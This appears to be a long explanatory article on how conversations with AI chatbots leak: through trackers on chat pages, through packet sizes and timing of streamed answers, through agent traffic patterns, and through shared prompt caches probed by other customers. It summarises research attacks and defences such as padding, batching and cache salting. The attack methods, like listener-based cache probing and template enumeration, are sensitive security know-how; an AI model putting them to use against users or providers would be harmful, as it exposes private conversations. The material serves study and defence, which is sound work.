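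It is much easier to get a company's promise that it keeps nothing than to get evidence of it. The Feishu link was strong evidence that somebody had kept a prompt, but no number of unused canary tokens could show that a company had deleted one. Continuous testing should catch thieves who use keys and resellers who click on links, but it will miss a reseller who quietly stores everything and sells it a year later. An auditor could inspect a provider's storage, but only on the day of the visit and only in the places the auditor knows about. Confidential computing is intended to replace some of the trust in these companies with technical proof, by running programs in hardware-protected memory designed to be unreadable by the machine's operator.

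For now, a customer who marks requests ZDR is probably still better off than one who doesn't, because an honest provider will then store less data that someone could steal. Relying on ZDR to protect a working key in a prompt would be a mistake.

### Trackers on the chat page

A conversation can also reach companies that have no part in producing the replies. Website owners commonly add small programs from Google, Meta and others to count visitors and measure whether advertisements work. These trackers run in the user's browser and can read much of what is on the page. Encryption doesn't hide the conversation from them, because the browser has already decrypted it for display.

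Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 25 general chatbot websites and 17 for health, law or education in May 2026. The researchers created accounts, submitted prepared questions, moved between conversations and recorded everything the browser sent out. They then searched the traffic to tracking companies for the prompts and for the titles the sites gave the conversations. Of the 42 sites, 21 sent titles to trackers and nine sent prompts word for word. Both totals appear to count iAsk twice because it has a separate companion mode.

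Network recordings show what data left the browser but not what triggered the transmission, so the researchers also used VisibleV8, a modified version of the Chromium browser that logs the calls web scripts make to the browser's functions. They ran separate sessions in which a user submitted a prompt, returned to an old conversation, deleted one, scrolled or clicked an unrelated button. They compared each session with the one in which the user only submitted a prompt to see which action had triggered a transmission. For each transmission containing a title or prompt, they checked which script had sent it and what that script had read from the page beforehand. If a script had read a title and then sent the same words to its owner, it had very likely taken them from the page.

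Trackers routinely collect the title of each page, which on a shop's website might be "Men's Running Shoes". Many chatbot sites treat each conversation as a page and generate its title from the user's question, so the same tracker collects a summary of what the user asked. On all nine sites that the researchers examined this way, the title leaked when the user opened an earlier conversation. On six, something leaked as soon as the user submitted a prompt. You.com put the prompt itself in the page's web address, so any tracker that recorded the address also received the prompt. On two other sites, Microsoft's Clarity, a tool that records visits so a site's owner can replay them, took the prompt from the box where the user typed it.

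Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked titles or prompts to trackers, 11 also sent a tracker the user's email address, and on eight of them a single company received both the address and the conversation data. The legal chatbot AI Lawyer sent the conversation's title and the user's email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request. Some sites first scrambled the address with a hash, a calculation that always turns the same address into the same string. Hashing offers little protection against a company that already knows the address and can do the same calculation.

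Bekos and colleagues show that tracking companies received this information, but not that anyone read it or used it for advertising. They tested from one location in the United States, accepted every consent request and ran only one session for most combinations of site and account. Less information may leak from users who refuse tracking or live under stricter privacy laws. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers in question during the study, and TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings after the researchers reported the problem, which suggests that operators can easily fix this kind of leak once they know about it.

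Several of the leaking sites had privacy notices saying that they did not sell user data or share it for targeted advertising. Their owners may have believed this and installed a standard tracker without considering what a page title contains on a chatbot site. As with ZDR, users could not tell from a sincere promise where their data went. A provider could fully honour ZDR for a prompt whose title was already on an advertising company's servers.

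Users have better defences here than against a dishonest reseller. Browser tools that block trackers would have prevented the leaks that Bekos and colleagues observed. Private chat modes, where available, also appear to help. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found outside companies' code on 17 of 20 popular chatbots, and on some, session-recording tools received whole conversations. In private chats, it found that no outside company received the content or the user's identity.

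Analytics companies can themselves be hacked. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had copied data from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse visits to its developer website. By OpenAI's account, the data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, prompts or keys, and OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. What an intruder can steal this way depends on what the client's website sends to the analytics company. When Bekos and colleagues tested the writing assistant Writesonic six months later, Mixpanel was one of six companies that received both users' email addresses and material from their conversations.

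## What encrypted traffic reveals through size and timing

A router, a reseller or a tracker can read a conversation as plain text. An internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi network sees only encrypted packets, but can record each packet's length and the time between packets.

Encryption barely changes the length of a message, so an eavesdropper can learn about an answer from the size of its encrypted messages. If a service sent each answer in one piece, the eavesdropper would learn only its total length. When a service streams a 300-token answer one token at a time, the eavesdropper sees 300 lengths and the 299 time gaps between messages, which form a pattern that depends on the text.

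### From token lengths to sentences

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed that token lengths alone could be enough to reconstruct much of an answer. At the time, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and several other assistants sent tokens as they generated them, without padding. Some services sent the whole answer so far again with every new token, but the increase in size from one message to the next still revealed the new token's length.

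A list of lengths can fit a huge number of sentences. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where the first gap needs a four-letter noun and the second a five-letter one. At least 880 nouns fit the first gap and 905 fit the second, which gives nearly 800,000 grammatical sentences. The attack still works because chatbots write predictably. The researchers trained language models to turn sequences of lengths into sentences, using sample answers from the assistant under attack so that the models learned its stock phrases. They also gave the models each guessed sentence as context for the next, since an answer that begins with how to apply itch cream will probably stay on that subject.

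The attack accurately reconstructed 27% of answers and inferred the topic of 53%. In one reconstructed answer, about a rash, "more details" became "some details" and "look like" became "feel like". Each wrong word is as long as the right one, and an eavesdropper would still have learned about the rash. The attack recovered only answers because the user's question usually travels as a single message, but an answer often repeats the question or makes it obvious.

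The attack is fairly easy to disrupt because it needs the length of nearly every token. Cloudflare, a company that runs models for other firms' apps, responded in March 2024 by adding text of random length to each token.

### Why the pace of an answer depends on its content

Padding changes the size of packets but not the gaps between them. If a model used the same amount of computation for every token, the gaps would be fairly even and reveal little. But many providers use speculative decoding, which generates some passages faster than others.

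*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) explains speculative decoding, which can double the speed of text generation. A large model has to generate tokens one after another, but it can check several proposed tokens at once, much faster than it could generate them. The provider therefore uses a small, fast model to draft the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. The system keeps the draft up to the first token on which the two models differ, then starts a new draft from there.

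The large model accepts more of the small model's draft when the text is predictable. After "the capital of France is", the small model will almost always draft the right word, and several tokens arrive in a burst. In an explanation of a rare drug interaction, it will be wrong more often, and the tokens will arrive more slowly. An eavesdropper who records the bursts and pauses can roughly tell which passages were easy to predict.

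Carlini and Nasr sent each of two prompts to a system many times, typically 100, and fitted a simple statistical model to the gaps between packets. On open-source systems, they could then tell which prompt had produced a new recording nearly every time. They could also identify the topic of a conversation on these systems, such as medical advice or help with code, with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or infer which language the user was writing in. They also recovered phone and credit card numbers on open-source systems, but only when the attacker controlled part of the victim's prompt.

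Timing is a fragile signal because a congested network or a busy server also delays packets. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used packet sizes instead in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. If a service sends all the accepted tokens of a draft together, a larger packet usually means that more of the draft was accepted. They ran a server more than 1,500 miles from the user and tried to identify which of 50 medical questions the user had asked. They identified the right question 77.6% of the time from packet sizes and 14.4% from the gaps between packets, compared with 2% for guessing. When they simulated a heavily loaded server, accuracy from timing fell to 6.4%, but accuracy from packet sizes did not change.

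The 77.6% figure assumes an attacker who knows all 50 possible questions and a model with little randomness in its choice of words. With more randomness, accuracy on the same server fell to 24%. In separate tests on three other drafting methods, Wei and colleagues reworded the questions after training the classifier, and the best accuracy for each method ranged from 19% to 40%. They also trained a classifier on a separate list of common diseases, without seeing any of the users' questions. It named a disease with similar symptoms 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for picking from the list at random. These lower figures probably better reflect what an eavesdropper could learn about a stranger. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) report that public services leak information through the same variations in timing and size.

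Speculative decoding can also leak stored text to an ordinary user. One of the methods that Wei and colleagues tested drafts by copying likely continuations from a store of text, instead of using a small model. When several tokens arrive together, the user can infer that the store contains that sequence. The researchers extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations. An operator that filled such a store with its customers' chats could expose one customer's chats to another, and the researchers recommend using only public data.

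### Whisper Leak

In Whisper Leak, an attack McDonald and Bar Or published in November 2025, an eavesdropper tries to tell whether a conversation is about one chosen topic, which is easier than reconstructing its text. They chose the legality of money laundering and wrote 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each version 100 times to each model, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added extra spaces to make each question unique, so that a provider could not speed up a reply by reusing stored work. For every reply, they recorded the packet sizes and the time between packets.

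The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on these recordings. The first, LightGBM, builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors made by the earlier ones. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network designed for sequences. The third, DistilBERT, is a small language model, which they adapted so its vocabulary included ranges of packet size and delay. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so a classifier could not succeed just by memorising the traffic from particular wordings.

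Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall. McDonald and Bar Or report a score that summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50% because money-laundering questions made up nearly half of the data.

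The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text says above 98% for these 17, but its table shows only 13 at 98% or more.) The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, perhaps because they sent text in larger pieces. For two of them, each packet carried about 55 tokens. Size was usually much more informative than timing. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100% using sizes alone and 64% using timing alone.

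A classifier that scores near 100% on this test might still miss other conversations about money laundering. Most of the target questions ask, in different words, whether it is illegal, so many of the answers were probably very similar, and the classifiers may have learned mainly to recognise the answer to that one question. Few of the random Quora questions would have had answers similar enough to be mistaken for it. A test against questions about tax evasion or bank secrecy would have been harder. However, the classifiers kept improving with more training data, and a long conversation would give an eavesdropper more traffic to analyse than the single exchanges McDonald and Bar Or tested.

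### One conversation in 10,000

In real traffic, far fewer than half of all conversations are about money laundering. Suppose an internet provider monitors 10,001 conversations, of which one is about the target topic, and its classifier catches half of all target conversations. The expected precision is

r / (r + N × f),

where r is the recall (0.5), N is the number of other conversations (10,000) and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of those other conversations that the classifier flags by mistake.

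| False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms | Expected correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.5 | about 5% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.5 | about 33% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.5 | about 83% |

If a classifier wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in a thousand, 19 of every 20 people it flagged would be innocent. For most of its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be well below one in 10,000.

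McDonald and Bar Or project precision at this same ratio of 10,000 to one. For 17 models, precision is 100% when the classifier catches 20% or less of the target conversations. When it catches half, precision stays at 100% for eight of those models but falls to 10.5% for four of the other nine. By the formula above, 10.5% corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,350 conversations. That is close to 2,343, a fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions, so the test set seems to have held about that many unrelated conversations. A precision of 10.5% would then mean one false alarm in the test, and 100% would mean none.

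No false alarms in 2,343 attempts is a good result, but it can't establish a false alarm rate below one in 10,000. A classifier with a true rate of one in 780 would pass a test of that size without error about one time in 20, and its precision would be only about 4%. The researchers repeated their tests with five random splits of the data, which helps somewhat, though every split drew on the same questions. They call the figures projections and advise reading them conservatively. That caution should carry more weight than the 100% figure, which reflects the size of the test more than how the classifier would perform in real surveillance.

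The attack can do harm even with low precision. At 5% precision, a flagged conversation would be worthless as proof, but the attack would reduce 10,001 conversations to about ten, few enough for a security service to investigate them all. Most of the people investigated would never have raised the topic.

An eavesdropper can also wait for a second conversation to reduce false alarms. Suppose the provider acts only when the classifier flags the same person twice, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of two false alarms is one in a million. The provider would still catch a quarter of the people who raised the topic twice, and its precision would rise from 5% to about 96%. Real errors are probably not independent, since somebody who often asks about banking law may trigger the classifier repeatedly, but watching people over time should still make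 the surveillance considerably more reliable.

### Padding, batching and decoy packets

The most thorough defence against size analysis is to make every packet the same size. When Wei and colleagues padded the text in each packet to 1,024 bytes, their attack did no better than guessing. The padded text took up 230 times as much space, but tokens are so small that a 500-token answer, sent one token per packet, would come to about half a megabyte, less than many photographs. A company that serves millions of people might still object to the extra data, and padding doesn't hide the time between packets.

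Random padding uses less bandwidth but is less effective. Wei and colleagues found that adding up to 48 random bytes per packet reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 100% to between 27% and 34%. Padding on this scale increased the text data by up to 8.7 times. On Microsoft's Azure service, random padding reduced the Whisper Leak score for GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. The random additions partly average out over hundreds of packets, and padding does not hide timing.

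Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, according to McDonald and Bar Or, who work there. The 92.9% score does not necessarily contradict this, because it comes from a test in which target conversations were common. Three other Azure models scored about 90% in the main experiment without padding, but their projected precision was only 1% to 2% when catching one target conversation in 20, with 10,000 other conversations for each target. Microsoft's judgement therefore seems reasonable for a single conversation and today's classifiers, but it is less reassuring for somebody whose traffic an eavesdropper collects for a year.

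Batching means holding back several tokens and sending them together. It hides the lengths of individual tokens and leaves fewer time gaps to measure, but the text appears on the screen in bursts. In simulations by McDonald and Bar Or, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. GPT-4o mini was an exception. The attack's score against it fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and McDonald and Bar Or don't know why. Batching also did little to protect Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent more than four tokens at a time. The attack still scored 99% against them. Wei and colleagues combined the output of 20 rounds of drafting, which cut the success of their attack from 65% to 9% for one drafting method but only from 100% to 52% for another. The wait between pieces of text grows in proportion to the number of rounds combined.

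A service can also inject decoy packets at random moments. This doesn't delay the real tokens, but it typically doubles or triples total traffic. In simulation, decoys reduced the attack's score for GPT-4o mini from 98.1% to 93.3%. When the attacker used sizes alone, the score fell from 90% to 72% for Grok 3 mini but didn't fall for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

After McDonald and Bar Or notified the companies, OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral all add random text to streamed answers. The scores for the 28 models predate these changes, so they don't measure what those four companies' services leak now. Some other providers declined to act or never replied.

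Users can protect themselves a little by avoiding sensitive topics on untrusted networks, using a virtual private network (VPN) and choosing services that don't stream, as McDonald and Bar Or suggest. A VPN hides which service someone is using from the local network, but the VPN company can still watch the packets that pass between its servers and the service. Turning off streaming removes the sequence of packets but leaves the total length, which is still somewhat revealing. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier given only the total volume of the reply sorted prompts into six categories with 37% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing.

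### Where the padding stops

A model provider's padding protects traffic only between the provider and its direct customer. For example, a medical app might use a model from a provider that pads or batches its packets. The app's server decrypts the answer, removes the padding and streams the text to the patient's phone, often one token at a time. An eavesdropper near the patient then sees the lengths that the provider had hidden.

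*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) compared seven common arrangements of this kind and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI and Google run on their own websites. The researchers trained classifiers to sort encrypted medical conversations into ten topics. The classifiers were right 73% of the time on traffic sent directly from GPT-4o's programming interface, which groups tokens together, and 92% of the time on traffic from a chatbot that passed GPT-4o's answers to users token by token. To prevent this extra leakage, the chatbot's maker would have had to change the chatbot's own streaming code. The researchers also found that popular software for building chatbots didn't support padding.

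Researchers have also tried to recover whole conversations from encrypted traffic. In one attack, the attacker first uses the same app as an ordinary customer and records conversations along with the traffic they produce. A language model then writes an answer that fits the victim's token lengths and resembles the recorded conversations whose traffic is closest to the victim's, while another model guesses the question. The attacker sends the guessed questions to the app and keeps those whose traffic looks most like the victim's.

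Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but they count a recovery as successful if it is at least 50% similar to the original. The medical questions meet that threshold easily because they all followed a similar template. Even the sample questions the attack started from had a similarity in meaning of 0.94, where 1 is identical. The legal conversations are better evidence. For answers from DeepSeek's chatbot, the attack raised character-by-character similarity from 0.42 to 0.90, which is close to reading the text. The attacker had thousands of similar legal conversations to learn from, so an unusual private conversation would probably be much harder to recover.

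### Traffic from agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by calling a model repeatedly and using tools, such as a search engine or a database. Its traffic shows how many calls it makes, how much text it sends each time and how long it pauses to use its tools. A coding agent and a travel-booking agent tend to differ in all three, regardless of the exact wording of their messages.

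*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) introduced *AgentPrint*, an attack that identifies which agent someone is using from encrypted traffic, then infers personal attributes from the mix of agents that person uses over time. It identified agents with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.866 out of 1. The second step doesn't need the content of any conversation, because the choice of agent can itself reveal something about a person, such as someone who uses a fertility agent every week for three months.

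In a 2026 benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues extended this to teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including fixing bugs, analysing contracts and clinical reasoning. A classifier identified the kind of task from the teams' encrypted traffic with the model about 86% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one agent in the team, it was right 67% of the time when the agents worked as equals and 78% when they worked under a central planner.

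Padding would help less with these agents than with a chatbot, because the order and timing of their calls identified the task more than half the time, even without packet sizes or data volumes. To hide that pattern, a service would have to add delays or fake calls, which would make the agents slower or more expensive.

The experiment favoured the attacker. Every task belonged to one of ten known kinds, all the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own machine, and the attacker knew where each task began and ended. An eavesdropper watching a real company's traffic would face a mixture of unfamiliar tasks running at the same time. Accuracy also fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on teams of equals and tested it on teams with a planner, or the reverse.

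Many employers want to know whether staff are running AI agents without permission, which gives them a reason to try this kind of analysis. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), the employer needs a point on the network from which to record the traffic and a separate trained classifier for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability, and it doesn't show which program or person was responsible. An employer that infers topics from the traffic will also learn things about its staff that have nothing to do with unauthorised software.

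## What a shared cache tells other customers

A customer of an AI service may need only an ordinary account to learn about another customer's requests, because the service may reuse work it did for one customer when it answers another. An eavesdropper studying encrypted traffic, by contrast, needs a position on the network.

### Why a familiar opening saves time

Prefix caching keeps the KV cache after an answer ends so that a later prompt with the same opening can skip part of the prefill. The match has to start at the first token because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. "Translate this letter into French" and "Translate this letter into Spanish" can share the results for their first four words, but they could share nothing if only one of them began with "Please".

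A prompt produces a cache hit if its opening is already in the cache, and a miss otherwise. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the difference in response time on an A100, a graphics chip common in data centres. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token arrived after 32.8 milliseconds for a hit and 149.6 milliseconds for a miss. A program can easily measure this gap of about a tenth of a second, though few people would notice it.

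In a cache that all customers share, a hit shows that somebody sent the same text recently. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers say they keep cache entries for between about five minutes and 24 hours. A hit doesn't reveal who sent the text, though that may be obvious if few people could have sent it, as with an unpublished draft of a merger agreement.

### Confirming a guess and recovering a text

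Somebody who already has a candidate text may need only one request to test it. Recovering an unknown text is much harder, and how much harder depends on the way the cache stores it. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, groups tokens into blocks of 16 and registers a hit only when a whole block matches. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, the number of possible blocks is

152,000^16 ≈ 10^83.

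Most of these are gibberish that a language model could rule out, but an attacker would still have to guess 16 tokens correctly before getting any sign of progress.

Addagada points out that this protection largely disappears when an app builds its prompts from a template. Suppose a bank's app requests an account's transactions with a prompt in which only the eight-digit account number changes. Anyone who knows the template has at most 10^8 numbers to try and can check any one of them with a single request. By working through a list of numbers, an attacker could learn which accounts somebody had looked up recently without recovering a prompt from scratch.

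The early attacks mostly tried to recover other customers' text. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) used the wait for the first token to recover text piece by piece. Sun and Xiao put the number of queries at about 113 per token. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented PromptPeek, an attack that used the order of the answers instead. SGLang, another program for running models, could move requests with the longest match in the cache to the front of the queue. The attacker sent a batch of guesses for the next token among filler requests, and the answer to a correct guess came back ahead of its turn.

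On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 99%, counting partial recoveries, when the attacker knew the template and wanted the user's input. The rate was 98% when the attacker knew the input and wanted the template, and 95% when the attacker had no background knowledge. With a known template, 60 requests were enough to recover a person's gender, age, weight and height.

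These experiments ran on the researchers' own machines. For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 to see whether they shared caches between customers. They sent long prompts of random letters, which nobody else could plausibly have sent, from one account, then prompts with the same opening from another. If the second account's prompts got responses faster than entirely new prompts did, the two accounts shared a cache. They counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

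Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search. For its chat model GPT-4o mini, customers shared a cache only within their own organisation. The cache hits also showed that each token in OpenAI's text-conversion model evidently depends only on earlier tokens, which OpenAI had not published. Otherwise, the model could not have reused a prompt's opening when the ending changed. Gu and colleagues didn't recover any customer's prompts, and at least five providers made changes after hearing from them.

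### Where the saved time goes

One defence is to delay the answer to a cache hit until a miss would have returned. Gu and colleagues proposed this, noting that the provider would still save computing time. In November 2026, Sun and Xiao of Johns Hopkins University showed that it fails because a hit shortens the wait for requests queued behind it.

The main serving programs work in steps, each starting as soon as the last one ends. In each step, the chip processes requests in order of arrival, up to a fixed number of tokens. When a cache hit lets the chip skip some of the work on one request, the requests behind it are processed sooner.

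Suppose the budget is 2,048 tokens a step. An attacker sends a probe, a 1,024-token text that somebody else may have sent. The attacker then sends seven unrelated 512-token requests, which Sun and Xiao call listeners. Each listener asks for one output token, so it finishes as soon as the system has processed its prompt. For simplicity, assume that nobody else is using the system and that a cache hit lets it skip the whole probe.

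| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Probe, listeners 1–2 | Listeners 3–6 | Listener 7 |
| Hit | Listeners 1–4 (probe skipped) | Listeners 5–7 | Not needed |

After a miss, the system has to process 1,024 + 7 × 512 = 4,608 tokens, which takes three steps. After a hit, it has to process 3,584, which takes two. Listeners that finish in the same step return together, so the attacker only has to count the groups to tell a hit from a miss. Delaying the probe's own answer doesn't help the provider, because it doesn't change that count.

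Each request queued behind a hit can gain the full time saved. In a test on an otherwise idle chip, a 1,024-token hit made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Steps can also magnify a small saving. With listeners sized to fit the budget, a hit of only 16 tokens moved seven of eight listeners forward by a whole step, about 156 milliseconds, while the probe's own wait hardly changed.

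### How well the attack works, and when it weakens

Sun and Xiao measure success by the attacker's advantage, the probability of answering "yes" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of answering "yes" when it isn't:

advantage = Pr("yes" | hit) − Pr("yes" | miss).

An attack's advantage is 0 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it is perfect. In the 16-token test, the advantage was 0.07 using the probe's own wait and 0.987 using the listeners.

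For a more realistic test, the researchers replayed a public record of conversation traffic from Microsoft's Azure service alongside the attack. With the system at up to half its capacity, a single probe had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. A repeat with every parameter fixed in advance gave the same result. To account for the other traffic, the attacker also sent listeners ahead of the probe to measure how much of each step other customers were using. Timing the probe alone gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at a quarter or half of capacity.

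Under load, each probe took between 20 and 176 requests, most of them listeners, sent so quickly that other customers' requests rarely came between them. An attacker might therefore need several accounts to stay within a provider's rate limits.

Even with an advantage of 0.98, the share of positive answers that are right depends heavily on how often the attacker's guesses are true, as with the classifiers for encrypted traffic. The researchers estimate that a "yes" would be right at least 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 were in the cache, but only at least 14% of the time if it were one in 1,000. The attack therefore suits somebody with a short list of good guesses. In one test, a victim put questions to a system that looks up passages from documents before answering. The attacker knew when the victim asked and had to say which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The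 attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle system and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% for random guessing.

At three-quarters of capacity, the attacker's advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, largely because the system had often deleted the victim's text to free memory before the probe arrived. Larger step budgets also reduce the advantage, because a short text then changes the number of steps less. On one chip with a default budget of 8,192 tokens, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45.

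Spreading requests across machines has a similar effect if the provider ignores what each machine has in its cache. With four machines taking requests in turn, one probe for a 1,024-token text had an advantage of at most 0.11, because it usually reached the wrong machine. But honest customers would miss the cache just as often, so the provider would lose much of the saving. When the researchers sent each request to the machine whose cache best matched it, the advantage rose to 0.60 to 0.71 for 1,024-token texts and was at least 0.90 for 4,096-token texts.

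Sun and Xiao didn't attack any live commercial service. Under load, their method confirms guesses about prompts but doesn't reconstruct unknown ones. The results are strong evidence against hiding cache hits as a defence, but don't show how exposed any particular provider's customers are.

### Why a visible benefit is also a leak

To hide a hit completely, a provider has to satisfy a condition called noninterference. Imagine two worlds that differ in one respect. In the first, the victim sends the text that the attacker is testing. In the second, the victim sends an equally long text that nobody else has sent. The attacker's view, V, is everything the attacker can observe about its own requests, including the timing and content of answers, bills and refusals. The distance between the two worlds is

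TV(V₁, V₂) = max over A of |Pr(V₁ ∈ A) − Pr(V₂ ∈ A)|,

where A can be any set of possible observations. This is called total variation distance, and it equals the advantage of the best possible attacker. Noninterference means that the distance is zero for every pattern of traffic and for any group of attacking accounts within the rate limits. A provider that accepts some leakage can allow the distance to reach a small number ε.

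Sun and Xiao prove that this leakage limits how much customers can gain from sharing. Suppose a customer's answers come faster because k other accounts have sent the same text. Now replace that text with fresh text in one of those accounts at a time. Each replacement can change the customer's view by at most ε, so all k together can change it by at most kε. If R is the range of the benefit, for instance the longest wait before a request times out, then

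expected gain ≤ R × k × ε.

If a shared cache doesn't leak information between accounts, a customer can't benefit from text that other accounts wrote. The provider can still keep the saving for itself, for example by using less electricity.

The theorem applies to customers who stay within the rate limits. It assumes that the attacker isn't using the other accounts and that those accounts fix the length of their answers in advance. What they send next may depend on when answers arrive but not on what is in them. The theorem also assumes that the time a step takes depends on the size of the requests and not on their content. That excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network, although the attack itself worked on one. The theorem holds however the provider identifies customers, so better detection of suspicious accounts doesn't get around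 it.

The bound is much tighter for private texts than for popular ones. With a timeout of 10 seconds and ε at 0.001, a text that one other account has sent can save a customer at most 10 milliseconds on average, well below the 68 milliseconds that a 1,024-token hit would normally save. If 1,000 accounts have sent the text, the bound rises to the full 10 seconds and no longer limits the saving. So the theorem doesn't rule out, in principle, sharing a popular template with little leakage, but a provider can't pass on the savings from private texts and also hide them.

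### Random delays, selective sharing and separate caches

Random delays have to be very long to hide a short saving, because an attacker can combine the timing of many listeners. In Addagada's simulations, random noise of about 20 milliseconds reduced the success of one attack from 100% to below 1% but left another at 100%. The same noise left the advantage of Sun and Xiao's attack at 0.987 or more on systems at up to half capacity. They also calculate the price of a particular kind of delay, one that follows an exponential distribution with mean μ. If a hit saves s seconds and the attacker uses k listeners on each side of the probe, then

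advantage ≥ 1 − e^(−ks/2μ).

With eight listeners on each side and a saving of 69 milliseconds, the provider would have to delay every answer by about 2.6 seconds on average to reduce this figure to 0.1, so turning the cache off would be better.

Selective sharing is meant to keep most of the benefit of a shared cache by restricting only risky reuse. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which user created each cache entry and flags the entry when a second user reuses it. Only the owner can then reuse the results stored beyond the flagged point, and other users have to build their own. An attacker who tries one name after another in a known template soon flags the template's last shared entry, and all later guesses miss the cache, even the correct one. The system reused up to 70% more of the cache than one that isolates every user.

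Pennas and colleagues prove that their rules hide other users' data, with two exceptions. An attacker can still test the first entry of a prompt, or get a hit by guessing correctly before anyone has triggered the flag. They estimate that a first guess would succeed for about 3% of prompts, but their simulated attacker was a language model filling in blanks, whereas someone checking for a specific name wouldn't need to guess. Sun and Xiao tested the system with its protection always on and detected the first hit with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags leaked almost as much, because where a victim's request leaves a flag affects how much of a later request can hit the cache.

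Separate caches remove the signal altogether. The system mixes a secret value called a salt into each account's cache labels, so identical texts from two accounts get different labels and never match. vLLM added this as an option after a vulnerability report in 2025. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI now separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace, which should stop strangers from testing each other's prompts through those companies' own services. A reseller that sends all its clients' requests through one account puts those clients in a single cache. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend that whoever can tell the clients apart should supply a separate salt for each.

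With separate caches, the system has to process the same text again for each customer. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that this made the typical wait for a 14-billion-parameter model's first token about 45% longer. On a different model running near capacity, with 64 customers using the same long opening, separate caches raised the wait from 0.54 seconds to about 1.8. Addagada suggests applying the salt only from the point where customers' prompts diverge, and estimates that a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones would keep 93% of the benefit of sharing. An outsider could still learn that somebody had used the shared opening, which is usually harmless. Addagada hasn't yet measured a working version.

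### Whether Mirage meets the November objection

Yan and Zhang designed Mirage to avoid that repeated work. Recovering an unknown text takes many guesses after the same opening, so Mirage counts how many different continuations a user tries after a sensitive opening. The first passes at full speed, but a second soon afterwards triggers a lockdown. From then on, a gateway between the model and the customer delays every answer to that opening until nearly all recent cache misses would have returned. The chip processes other requests during the delay.

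Mirage cut the success rates of three older attacks on three models from as high as 92% to 0.4% or less, and it barely slowed ordinary public traffic. Yan and Zhang also prove that, during a lockdown, no test of an answer's timing can have an advantage greater than δ, the remaining distance between the first-token waits for hits and misses. The proof assumes that the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more. δ depends on how well the system estimates the timing of a miss, so they tested this with classifiers, which scored between 0.53 and 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

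Mirage's threat model looks broad enough to include the November attack, since the attacker may open several accounts, send carefully timed batches and observe the timing of all their own answers. But the proof covers only the timing of the probe's own answer, and a further safeguard scrambles the order of answers only among requests with the same protected opening. Listeners contain unrelated text, so Mirage would normally let them through without delay. They would also be answered sooner after a hit, because the chip moves straight on to them. This time saving is Mirage's main performance advantage, but it would also reveal the hit to the attacker.

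Sun and Xiao tested an idealised version of Mirage's approach, though not Mirage itself. In their version, the probe's answer looked exactly like a miss, but the listeners still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on idle systems running vLLM and SGLang. Mirage also runs on SGLang, but Yan and Zhang used a scheduler that puts the longest cache match first instead of serving requests in order of arrival. The exact figure for their set-up could therefore differ, but the attack would probably still work.

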